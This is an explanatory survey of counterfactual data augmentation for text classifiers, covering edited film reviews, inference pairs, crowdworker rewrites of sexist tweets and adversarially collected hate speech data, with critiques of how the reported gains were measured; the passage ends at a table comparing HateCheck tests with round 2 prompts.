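# Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Hate Speech, Sexism and Fact-Checking Classifiers

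## Edited training pairs and what they did for sentiment and inference

Counterfactual data augmentation prepares training data for text classifiers, which sort texts under labels such as "positive" and "negative" or "hateful" and "not hateful". Someone edits a labelled text just enough to make a different label correct, then adds the edited copy to the training data alongside the original. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) proposed the method and tested it on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Other groups have since used it to detect sexism and hate speech and to check facts.

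The method addresses a common problem, which is that classifiers learn whatever correlates with the label in their training data, even if it is irrelevant. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on IMDb film reviews, it gave heavy negative weight to "horror" and heavy positive weight to "romantic", though both words name genres rather than express opinions. A feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but does not determine it is called a *spurious feature*. A *core feature*, such as "dull" in a negative review, is part of what the classifier should detect and should hold across datasets. Relying on spurious features is fairly harmless with film reviews, but a hate speech detector that treats any mention of Muslims as a sign of hate will flag ordinary posts by and about them.

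### How an edit takes a cue's value away

The invented review "A horror film with a gripping second half" is labeled positive. An editor can make it negative by replacing "gripping" with "dull." The review before the change is the *original example*, the review after it is the *edited example*, and together they form a *pair*. *Counterfactually augmented data* is training data to which someone has added such edited examples.

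In a small hypothetical training set, horror films mostly got bad reviews and romances mostly got good ones. Editors write one edited copy of every review, swapping "gripping" and "dull" wherever they appear and leaving the genre words alone, since genre doesn't affect the label. The number of reviews that contain each word changes as follows.

| Word | Originals only: positive | Originals only: negative | With edited copies: positive | With edited copies: negative |
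|---|---|---|---|---|
| horror | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| romance | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| gripping | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| dull | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

Before the editing, a classifier that labeled every text containing "horror" negative was right 80% of the time. With the edited copies added, it is right only half the time, which is no better than chance. The same happens whatever the original split. If a word occurs in *p* positive and *n* negative originals, and every edited copy keeps the word but has the opposite label, the word occurs in *p* + *n* positive and *p* + *n* negative texts.

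But the same calculation applies to any word that editors leave in place, including words that are relevant to the label. Much of the later dispute is about this.

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) used a toy model to explain why a classifier might rely on "horror" when it could use "dull". In the model, a core variable and a spurious one share a common cause, but only the core variable affects the label. If the core variable is measured exactly, ordinary regression gives the spurious one a weight of zero. If it is measured with noise, the spurious variable gets a weight above zero, which grows with the noise. They argue that a network is in much the same position when it has learned imperfect representations from limited text. Editing then works like an experimental intervention. It changes the core variable and leaves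 the rest unchanged, which breaks the link between the label and the spurious variable.

They also ran a check on real text, using random words to replace the passages that people had marked as the reason for each label. A linear classifier's accuracy then dropped by about 11% on IMDb and 29% on Yelp reviews. Replacing everything except those passages lowered its accuracy by about 10% on IMDb but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. On sentence inference, replacing the unmarked words lowered accuracy on outside data by 2.3 to 5.5%, so those words apparently still helped with that task.

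### Adding edits, substituting edits, and how to score the result

A team that has 1,700 labelled reviews and pays for 1,700 edits can test the edits in two ways. In an *addition* test, it compares a classifier trained on the 1,700 originals with one trained on all 3,400 texts. This shows whether the edits were better than nothing, but not whether a gain came from the editing or just from the extra text. In a *substitution* test, the team compares a classifier trained on the same 3,400 texts with one trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews. This shows whether the money was better spent on edits or on fresh examples. Edits that pass the addition test can still fail the substitution test.

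Results also depend on where the test texts come from. An *in-domain* test uses held-out data from the training source, while an *out-of-domain* test uses data collected elsewhere in a different way. Spurious features often work well in-domain because the held-out texts share the quirks of the training texts. A classifier that stops using these features will probably do slightly worse in-domain, but researchers hope it gains more out-of-domain.

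The studies on sentiment and inference mostly report accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy is misleading for abuse detection because most posts are harmless. If 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate but useless. *Macro F1* reduces this problem by averaging the F1 scores of the classes, so that both count equally. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given that label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of texts in the class that were given the label). The detector that flags nothing scores 0.95 on harmless posts and 0 on hateful ones, for a macro F1 of 0.47. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless texts flagged as harmful, is 0%, and its *false negative rate*, the share of harmful texts missed, is 100%.

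Three classifiers come up repeatedly. Logistic regression gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. BERT is a neural network that Google trained on a large body of general text. Researchers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on labelled examples. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on more text.

### Film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews, drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive, and gave each review to two workers. The workers had to edit the review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision, threw out about 2%, and kept one per original. That left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Each revision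 took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The whole study, including the part on inference, cost $10,778.

The edits were more inventive than swapping adjectives. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the wildest and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "thriller-drama".

A linear classifier trained on the originals got 80.0% of the original test reviews right and 51.0% of the edited ones. Trained on the edited reviews alone it failed the other way round, with 91.2% on edited and 58.3% on original reviews. That is roughly what one would expect if genre and other bystander words were carrying much of the load, because in the edited copies those words go with the wrong label. BERT was sturdier. Its accuracies (in %) were:

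| BERT trained on | Original IMDb | Edited IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 87.4 | 82.2 | – | – | – |
| 1,700 originals + 1,700 edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
| 3,400 originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

Adding the edits to 1,700 original reviews raised BERT's score on original reviews by 1.1 points. Using the edits instead of 1,700 more originals lowered it by 1.7 points. Quoting either figure without describing the comparison can make the method look harmless or harmful in-domain.

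At equal training-set size, models trained on the edited data did clearly better out of domain. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp. Across five kinds of classifier and three outside datasets, the edited training set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. Some of the weaker models gained far more than BERT; a small recurrent network went from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* when they retrained BERT on these pairs at constant size. Macro F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.85 in-domain and rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on tweets.

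The 95.1% on edited IMDb reviews is the most striking number in the table but probably the least informative, because the same pool of editors, following the same instructions, produced both the test reviews and the edited training reviews. The edits also had a recognisable style, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results are more informative, although the Amazon and Yelp datasets also consist of customer reviews, in which people praise and complain much as they do about films.

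The loss of in-domain accuracy disappeared when there was plenty of original data. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 93.2% on the original test set, with or without the 1,707 edited reviews in its training data. Adding them raised its accuracy on edited reviews from 88.3% to 93.9%.

### Sentence inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors". The standard training set, SNLI, has 570,000 such pairs. Crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given premise and label, and they fell into habits, such as putting "no" or "nobody" into contradictions. As a result, a classifier that never sees the premise can label 69% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for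 always choosing the most common label.

Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite the hypothesis of each sampled pair to fit each of the two other labels, and then had the premise rewritten the same way, giving four edits per original. Other workers checked the labels. The researchers dropped about 9% of the data, which left 6,664 edited pairs for training. With about 1,700 originals, the training set had 8,300 pairs.

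The edits weakened the wording cues. A network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the 8,300 augmented ones. BERT, which was given both sentences, lost more accuracy on unedited test data than it had with film reviews. With training sets of equal size, its accuracy on SNLI fell from 77.8% to 73.5%, while on pairs with an edited premise it rose from 44.6% to 64.6%. All these test pairs came from SNLI or from edits of SNLI, so it was still unclear whether the model had become better at inference in general.

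Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on five different samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, with 20 runs each. They tested generalization on MNLI, an inference dataset whose premises come from ten sources of text, while SNLI's are all scene descriptions. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals improved results, but the augmented set did no better than ordinary sets of the same size.

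Their simple and convincing explanation for the gain over the originals is that more text means more variety. The originals contained 21,500 distinct four-word sequences, the augmented set 42,500, and an ordinary SNLI sample of the same size 60,200. An edited pair repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a fresh pair would. If workers needed about as long for an edit as for a new example, as earlier work by Bowman's group had suggested, there was no obvious reason to pay for edits.

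In one part of a set of stress tests, RoBERTa did worse after training on the augmented data than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. This part appends the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the right answer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

### Too few kinds of edit

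Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found this to be true and gave a general explanation of what went wrong. In their main example, the premise describes two children eating a pizza, and an editor turns the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, so "two" is just as much a core feature. But because "two" appears in both versions of the hypothesis, under opposite labels, it loses its predictive value, as "horror" did.

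Joshi and He modelled the effect of such edits in a simple setting. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the features of a text scatter around *yμ*, where *μ* is a fixed vector with one part for the core features and another for the spurious ones. An ideal edit moves all the core features to the mean of the opposite class and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. A linear classifier fitted to originals and ideal edits puts no weight on the spurious features. If the edits move only some of the core features, the others stay the same while the label flips. Nothing in the data then distinguishes these unedited core features from spurious ones, so the classifier gives them no weight either. Joshi and He proved that when the edited features carry a small enough part of the signal, the classifier has a larger error than it would have had without the edits.

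To see whether this happens with real text, they sorted the inference edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type: swapping a word, inserting words, deleting words, changing a number, changing a negation, replacing a phrase. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type and tested it on edits of every type. The comparison model got 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Some of the accuracies (in %):

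| RoBERTa trained on | Tested on word swaps | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved results on that type but worsened them on the others, by as much as 14 points when models trained on insertions were tested on negation. Phrase replacements generalized better, probably because they are a loose category that overlaps with much of the others.

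This suggests making the edits more varied, and the evidence for that is decent. With the training set held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the researchers mixed in more types of edit. Adding more edited examples did not make up for a lack of variety. Augmented data beat ordinary SNLI data of the same size only below about 2,000 examples, and above that the ordinary data did better. On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, additional edits worsened results on outside data.

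A stronger model also had less to gain from the edits. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with augmented data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the spread of the runs. RoBERTa did worse with augmented data, scoring 70.0% compared with 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He think that a better pretrained model can already learn from ordinary examples most of what it would learn from the edits. Huang and colleagues had found a tie for RoBERTa, so neither study found a gain for that model.

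The word counts in the invented example assume that editors leave spurious words alone, but the inference editors did not leave negation words alone. Adding "not" is the quickest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction, and after the editing, contradictions made up an even larger share of the hypotheses with a negation word. Accuracy on the negation stress test was 49.6% with augmented data, compared with 57.5% with ordinary data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, it was 55.7%, compared with 63.3%.

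None of these studies tests why edited pairs helped more with film reviews than with inference, but the edits suggest a reason. Changing a review from positive to negative usually means removing most of its praise, because any that remains would leave the verdict mixed. The editor therefore has to change nearly all the core features. Changing one word is enough to break an entailment, so the other words that could have broken it stay the same in both versions. If this explanation is right, the benefit for a new task should depend on how much of the relevant wording an edit must change to flip the label.

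These experiments date from the period of BERT and RoBERTa, and larger models have since raised the baseline. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs. It then averaged 59.6% on hard inference tests from outside SNLI, compared with 48.4% for a large BERT-style model trained on all of SNLI, but it had scored 64.8% before fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on newly written inference items without the usual wording cues, and all eight scored between 93% and 98%. When the nouns were deleted, however, every model kept more of its accuracy on new items with such cues than on those without them.

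## Sexist tweets rewritten by crowdworkers

Changing one word is often enough to remove the sexism from a tweet. In that respect sexism detection is closer to sentence inference than to film reviews, so one might expect edited pairs to help less. In *Call me sexist, but* (2021), Samory, Sen and colleagues at GESIS, a German social science institute, had crowdworkers rewrite about 1,300 sexist texts and trained classifiers with and without the rewritten versions. An earlier draft appeared as *Unsex me here* (2020).

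### A definition taken from psychology

The editors first needed a definition of sexism, and earlier researchers had used several. Some counted only hostility, while others included compliments that portray women as fragile. Samory and colleagues used psychological scales, questionnaires that measure an attitude by how strongly people agree with statements such as "Men are better leaders than women." They collected 941 statements from 29 scales, the oldest from 1936. They dropped 105 that were too sexual, too specific to one culture or dependent on the reader's gender, and another 72 that were near-duplicates. Of the remaining 764 statements, 536 were sexist and 228 were reversed items, which a sexist respondent would reject.

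They used these scales to derive a codebook with four kinds of sexist content. A text may prescribe how women or men should behave, assert differences between the sexes, justify inequality between them, or deny that inequality exists and reject feminism.

Scale items are politely worded and tweets often aren't, so the codebook treats phrasing separately from content. A text counts as sexist if either one is sexist. A tweet's phrasing is sexist if it insults someone because of their sex, whatever the tweet claims, but a tweet that is merely rude is "uncivil but non-sexist".

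Five workers rated each text, and at least three had to find it sexist. Their agreement was 0.62 for content and 0.82 for phrasing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sources differ on how often their verdicts matched the psychologists' own coding of the scale items. The 2020 draft gives 743 matches out of 764, or 97%, but *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, 2025), a guide that uses this dataset as its worked example, gives 86%.

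### Five sources, three of them second-hand

Three of the five sources were sets of tweets from earlier work. Waseem and Hovy had searched Twitter for keywords likely to turn up abuse. The tweets they labelled sexist became the "hostile" set, and those they labelled neither sexist nor racist became the "other" set. Jha and Mamidi had added a "benevolent" set of seemingly kind tweets that imply women need special protection.

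Samory and colleagues collected the fourth set themselves by searching for tweets from 2008 to 2019 that contained the phrase "call me sexist, but". They deleted the phrase before anyone rated the tweets because raters in a pilot study had taken it as a sign that something sexist would follow. The scale items were the fifth source.

| Source | Texts | Rated with the codebook | Found sexist | Edits kept |
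|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tweets | 2,866 | 678 | 278 | 567 |
| Benevolent tweets | 678 | 678 | 183 | 396 |
| Other tweets | 7,960 | 678 | 8 | 21 |
| "Call me sexist, but" tweets | 3,826 | 1,280 | 773 | 1,134 |
| Scale items | 764 | 764 | 536 | 129 |

The new ratings differed from many of the old labels. Only 41% of the sampled hostile tweets and 27% of the benevolent ones were sexist according to the codebook. Many of the others were just rude. In one, the writer wished that someone called Kat would be hit by a bus, and ended with the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest. Seven West Media's *mkr 2015 media kit* (2015) lists Kat among the contestants, although Samory and colleagues describe her as a TV host.

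She appears in a sexism dataset because the show's initials were one of Waseem and Hovy's search terms. In *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, Klubička and Fernández (2018) found the show's name or initials in about 13.6% of the tweets labelled sexist. About 30% of all the hateful tweets, sexist or racist, contained "RT", which marks a retweet. Quoting a hateful tweet was enough for a tweet to be labelled hateful, even if the person quoting it objected to it.

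Words about sport were another accidental cue. Many of the sexist tweets complained about female football commentators, so "football", "sport" and "announcer" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, though at most about 5% were. They also found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, so a classifier could do well by learning how those two accounts wrote.

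Samory and colleagues used a rule that needs no training to show how easy the older data were to classify. The rule calls a text sexist if it contains any word from a list of gendered words, such as "mother" or "waitress". It reached a macro F1 of 73% on the three older sets with their original labels. The rule flags every tweet that mentions a mother, sexist or not, but it scored well because the sexist and non-sexist tweets in these sets were about different subjects. A trained classifier's high score on the same data is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what sexism is.

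Perspective, a commercial Google tool that rates how toxic a comment is, had the lowest scores on all the tweet datasets. It could detect sexism in aggressive tweets but tended to miss it in neutral or friendly ones.

### What the workers had to do

The workers came from Mechanical Turk. They had to live in the United States and have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 99%. They also had to label at least four of five test sentences correctly, and according to Fröhling they could take the test only once.

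Each worker had to edit a sexist text as little as possible so that it was no longer sexist but still made sense. Workers had to leave harmless sentences alone unless doing so would make the text incoherent. In one example, "women are usually not as smart as men" becomes "women are usually not as tall as men". The edited sentence still compares women unfavourably with men, but on height instead of intelligence. A classifier that relies on "women" or "not as … as men" to detect sexism gets one of the two sentences wrong.

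Other edits removed the reference to gender. One worker changed a sentence saying that women should not be allowed to drive trucks with trailers to be about people without a proper license. In a pair from Sen and colleagues, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". A classifier can label both pairs correctly just by checking for a gender word.

Sen and colleagues distinguish *construct-driven* edits, which change the words that express what the classifier should detect, from *construct-agnostic* edits, such as adding a negation, which would work for many tasks. For sexism, they counted an edit as construct-driven if it added or removed a gender word. By that count, 79% of the edits were construct-driven, while only 10% added or removed a negation.

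Workers earned 20 cents per edit, compared with the 65 cents Kaushik and colleagues had paid for revising a whole film review. Many texts got more than one edit. Raters then judged the edited texts the same way as the originals, and the researchers discarded any that raters still found sexist. That left 2,247 edits by the paper's count, which cost about $450, excluding the ratings. The released dataset has 2,292.

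### Edits in one direction only

All of the edits turned sexist texts into non-sexist ones. In the record for *The 'Call me sexist but' Dataset (CMSB)*, the researchers explain that they did not ask anyone to do the reverse, "for ethical reasons". The decision is understandable, since the reverse would have meant paying people to write new sexist material, but it affects what the edits can do for a classifier.

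Editors revised the film reviews in both directions, so any word they left alone ended up equally common in both classes. One-way edits can't achieve that. Suppose a word that editors never touch occurs in a share *a* of the sexist texts and a share *b* of the unedited non-sexist texts. If edited texts then make up half of the non-sexist class, as they did in this study, the word's share in that class rises to (*a* + *b*)/2, while its share in the sexist class remains *a*. The gap between the classes shrinks from *a* − *b* to (*a* − *b*)/2, halving the word's advantage as a cue.

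Words that editors usually remove can become more useful as cues for a classifier. In this invented example, editors always keep "football" and remove "women" four times out of five.

| Word | Share of sexist texts | Share of non-sexist texts, before edits | Share of non-sexist texts, half of them edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| football | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| women | 60% | 40% | 26% |

The gap for "football" falls from 8 points to 4, while the gap for "women" grows from 20 points to 34. This makes "football" a less useful cue for a classifier trained on this mixture, and "women" a more useful one.

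One-way editing also adds only harmless examples, which were already plentiful. Studies cited by Wiegand and colleagues estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so sexist tweets are much harder to find than harmless ones. The edits do supply harmless texts that closely resemble sexist ones, which a random sample of tweets would rarely contain.

A third problem is that the workers' writing habits end up in only one class, so a classifier can treat phrases they favour as signs of a non-sexist text. Samory and colleagues limited edits to half of the non-sexist class because of this risk. With the limit, a classifier must also learn to recognise ordinary harmless tweets, but every text that sounds like a worker's edit is still labelled non-sexist.

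### Scores with and without the edits

This was a substitution test, as defined in the previous section. The researchers balanced the two classes, then replaced half of the non-sexist texts with edited copies of sexist ones, so edits made up a quarter of the training data and the total size stayed the same. They did this separately for the older tweets, the "call me sexist, but" tweets and all five sources combined. They trained logistic regression, BERT and an older type of neural network, and repeated everything on five random splits into 70% training and 30% test data.

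They also had two versions of each test. The original contained ordinary sexist and non-sexist texts. In the edited version, which they call adversarial, every non-sexist text was a worker's edit. The scale items served as a further test. GESIS's *The “Call Me Sexist But” Dataset* (2021), a blog post about the project, explains that a good classifier should pass the tests that psychologists designed for people.

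Logistic regression trained on the older tweets scored around 90% F1 on the original test tweets and below 70% on the edited versions. Much of what it had learned was evidently about subject matter, which edits leave mostly unchanged. When the training data included edited tweets, the classifier did at least as well on the edited test tweets as on the originals.

That is the largest effect in the study, and the hardest to interpret. As with the edited film reviews, the same pool of workers wrote the edits for both training and testing. If the edited texts were just harder cases, one would expect at least some of the drop to remain. But a classifier can easily do well on the edited test by looking for gender words, which most edits add or remove, or by learning to recognise the workers' style. BERT could often recognise edited film reviews, and if the same is possible with tweets, it would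 be enough to raise the score considerably. Sen and colleagues later left edited texts out of all their tests because such texts inflate the results.

The classifiers trained with edits also scored higher on the original tests of ordinary tweets, but Samory and colleagues describe the difference as within statistical error. With training sets of equal size, BERT had scored slightly lower on ordinary film reviews when trained with edits, but edits made up half of that training data, compared with a quarter here.

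On the scale items, BERT trained on all five sources with edits had the best result, 0.63, compared with 0.60 without the edits. I would not conclude much from a difference this small.

Only 228 of the scale items are non-sexist, so a balanced test has at most 456 items. At that size, the standard error of a single score is about 0.02. Samory and colleagues call this result out-of-domain, but the combined training data also included scale items. Training on the scale items alone gave 72%, which suggests that the items are difficult in themselves, not just unlike tweets.

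Nearly all of the measurable improvement therefore appears on tests that contain the same kind of edits as the training data. The study can't show how much of it is real learning and how much is familiarity with the edits, but two further results suggest some real learning. One is that classifiers trained with edits caught between 1 and 10% more of the original sexist texts, depending on the dataset, and workers hadn't edited those texts. If the overall score on original tests barely moved, though, these classifiers may also have flagged more harmless tweets.

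The other result comes from an analysis of BERT's errors. The version trained with edits was better at telling sexist rude texts from other rude texts, a distinction the older labels had blurred. Both versions had trouble with benevolent sexism, texts that justify inequality, and texts on which the human raters disagreed. Sen and colleagues later provided firmer evidence on generalization by testing on sexism data collected elsewhere, where they found a gain.

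### From "kat" to "girl"

When trained without edits, logistic regression gave "kat", the name of a cooking contestant, one of its heaviest word weights. The name is clearly a spurious feature, since it has no bearing on sexism elsewhere. With edits in the training data, it was no longer among the most heavily weighted words. Edited tweets that kept Kat's name would have this effect, but so would removing half the ordinary non-sexist tweets, some of which were about her.

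The most informative words now included "sexist" and "girl" as signs of sexism, and "people" and "kid" as signs of its absence. Samory and colleagues consider these features more general and more sensible than the ones they replaced. They are certainly better in both respects than "kat", and a classifier that relies on them should work better on tweets about other subjects.

But one would also expect these new weights from the way the workers edited. "People" is the obvious replacement for "women" when making a sentence harmless, as in the example about truck drivers, so its weight may partly reflect the workers' habits. Most statements that mention women or men are not sexist, even though most sexist statements do mention them. Whether "girl" is a core feature of sexism or another spurious one therefore depends on the texts the classifier will be used on. *Counterfactually Augmented Data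 and Unintended Bias* (2022) later examined how such weights harm the classification of ordinary posts about women.

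## Hate speech data built by tricking a model and then editing the entries

The sexism editors only turned sexist texts into harmless ones. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), a larger project on hate speech, annotators also turned harmless texts into hateful ones. The project combined these label-changing edits with adversarial data collection, in which people write texts meant to fool a classifier and researchers then retrain it on those texts. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 English entries, 54% of them hateful. About 15,000 are edits of other entries.

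The researchers defined hate as abuse that targets a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. They gave the annotators a list of groups to focus on, including Muslims, trans people and refugees. Abuse of men, white people or heterosexuals did not count as hate.

### Four rounds against four models

The first model, M1, was a RoBERTa classifier trained on 11 older datasets with a total of 468,928 texts. Annotators typed in a text, saw immediately whether M1 had misclassified it, and used what they learned to write the next one. The researchers then trained M2 on the older datasets plus the round 1 entries, and the annotators tried to fool M2. They repeated this process for M3 and M4.

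| Round | What the annotators did | Entries | Share of edits | Model attacked | Entries that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented texts freely | 11,157 | none | M1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | Worked from prompts about known weaknesses | 9,996 | half | M2 (adds round 1) | 34.3% |
| 3 | Adapted hateful material found online | 9,950 | half | M3 (adds round 2) | 27.8% |
| 4 | Did the same, each for an assigned group | 10,152 | half | M4 (adds round 3) | 27.7% |

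Round 2 had 22 prompts, most describing a kind of text that earlier research had found hard to classify. One was for hate phrased as a rhetorical question, and another was for harmless complaints about an object such as a sofa. In rounds 3 and 4, the annotators had to substantially change anything they found online before entering it, so the whole dataset is synthetic.

The annotators earned £16 an hour and had half a day of training. More than half had experienced online abuse. Because the team was small, individual annotators influenced the data noticeably. Round 2 scores were high when the same people had written the training and test entries, but dropped substantially when some annotators' work was held out of training. The researchers therefore took about half of each test set from annotators who had written nothing in the training data. The studies of film reviews and sexism lacked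 this safeguard.

### Edits made without feedback

From round 2 on, the annotators also edited entries to change the label. They did this offline, without seeing how the model classified the edited entries. Each edit had to be realistic, clearly meet the definition of its new label, and add to the variety of the dataset. It also had to be as small as those three rules allowed. Giving minimal change the lowest priority was probably sensible, because Joshi and He found that a narrow range of edits can do harm.

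The annotators commonly used four strategies. They replaced the target, for example changing "black people" to "the local council". They reversed the sentiment, for example by calling it wonderful to have gay people around. They also negated attacks, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", and quoted hate speech to comment on it.

Changing the target removes the group's name but keeps the abuse, and reversing the sentiment does the opposite. A classifier trained on plenty of both can't rely on the group's name or the abusive words alone. It has to detect whether the abuse is about the group, whereas checking for gender words was enough for most of the sexism edits.

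Editing in both directions also evens out the word counts within the pairs, as it did for the film reviews. The researchers later found 18 edits that had mistakenly left the label unchanged.

Three to five colleagues checked each original entry that had fooled the model, but only one checked each edit. Experts reviewed the disputed cases, between 760 and 981 per round. Agreement on the originals was 0.82 in round 2 but only 0.55 and 0.52 in rounds 3 and 4, when more of the hate was implicit. Some of the later edits probably have debatable labels.

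### Scores by round

The error rate halved over the four rounds, falling 27 points, but 20 of those points came between M1 and M2, before any model had trained on edits. M3, the first model trained on edits, lowered the rate by another 6.5 points, and M4 lowered it by 0.1.

Each rate also comes from different texts. The annotators got better at fooling models as they went along, so the rates may understate the improvement. On the other hand, the rates from round 2 on seem to include the edits, which annotators wrote without feedback and which may have been easier to classify. Scores on fixed test sets allow a fairer comparison. The macro F1 scores were:

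| Trained on | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets (M1) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| + round 1 (M2) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| + round 2 (M3) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| + round 3 (M4) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Round 1 only | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Round 2 only | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Round 3 only | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
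| Round 4 only | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Here the big gain does come with round 2, the first to include edits. M3 beat M2 by 11 to 14 points on the last three tests, and M4 did almost no better than M3. The researchers had put 100 copies of the round 2 entries into M3's training data, but a single copy worked nearly as well. Adding about 8,000 round 2 texts to some 480,000 others raised macro F1 by roughly 8 points on each of these tests.

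### Separating the edits from everything else

Vidgen and colleagues never trained a model on the same entries with and without the edits, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of editing. The closest comparison is between the model trained only on round 1, which has no edits, and the one trained only on round 2, which is similar in size but half edits. The round 2 model scored 30 points higher on the round 3 test and 23 points higher on the round 4 test.

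But the rounds differ in other ways. In round 2, the annotators had more practice, and the prompts steered them towards known model weaknesses. Round 1 was 65% hateful, while round 2 was evenly split between hateful and non-hateful entries. Some annotators also entered the same text more than once in round 1, according to the notes to the released data (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021, *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset*).

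The tests are also a problem, because from round 2 on half of their entries are edits too. A classifier that gives both texts of every pair the same label gets exactly half the texts right, and its macro F1 can't exceed 0.5. The round 1 model scored 0.48 and 0.52 on the last two tests, about what one would expect if it mostly ignored the edited words. Training on pairs raises scores on such a test whether or not it helps with ordinary posts.

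Large language models don't seem to fail in this way. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), DeepSeek labelled both texts correctly in 87.7% of edited film-review pairs, close to the 87.9% expected if its mistakes on the two texts were unrelated.

Two other results in the table make it more likely that the edits contributed to the gain. First, round 3 had no prompts, yet the model trained only on round 3 did about as well on the later tests as the model trained only on round 2, so the prompts aren't needed to explain the gain. Second, the round 2 model scored 0.81 on the round 1 test, which contains no edits, while the round 1 model scored 0.63 on the round 2 test. What the model learned from round 2 carried over better, though the round 1 test may just be easier.

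The released data link each edit to its original, so anyone can run the missing comparison. Sen and colleagues later ran a controlled test with these edits.

### HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues also used an outside test, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). It contains 3,728 short test cases in 29 sets, each aimed at one specific weakness. Eighteen sets contain hateful texts and eleven contain harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues chose the weaknesses by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They filled sentence templates with seven target groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped that case and all others from the same template.

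M1 got 60% of HateCheck right and M4 got 95%. M1's score was very low, since labelling every case hateful would get 69% right. M4 got 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones right. Perspective, the best of the four systems Röttger and colleagues had tested, got 90% of the hateful cases right but only 48% of the harmless ones.

M2 scored 91% on hateful cases and 67% on harmless ones, or roughly 84% overall. About two-thirds of the rise therefore came before any model had trained on edits. Most of the remaining rise came from harmless cases, where accuracy went from 67% to 93%. Edits might well help there, because many of them show a hateful phrase in a harmless setting, but the round 2 prompts were also designed to elicit that kind of text.

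The prompts overlap with HateCheck to a worrying degree:

| HateCheck test | Perspective's accuracy | Prompt in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful statement made harmless by negation | 3.8% | Counter speech using negation |
| Denouncing hate while quoting it | 15.6% | Counter speech that refers to or quotes hate |
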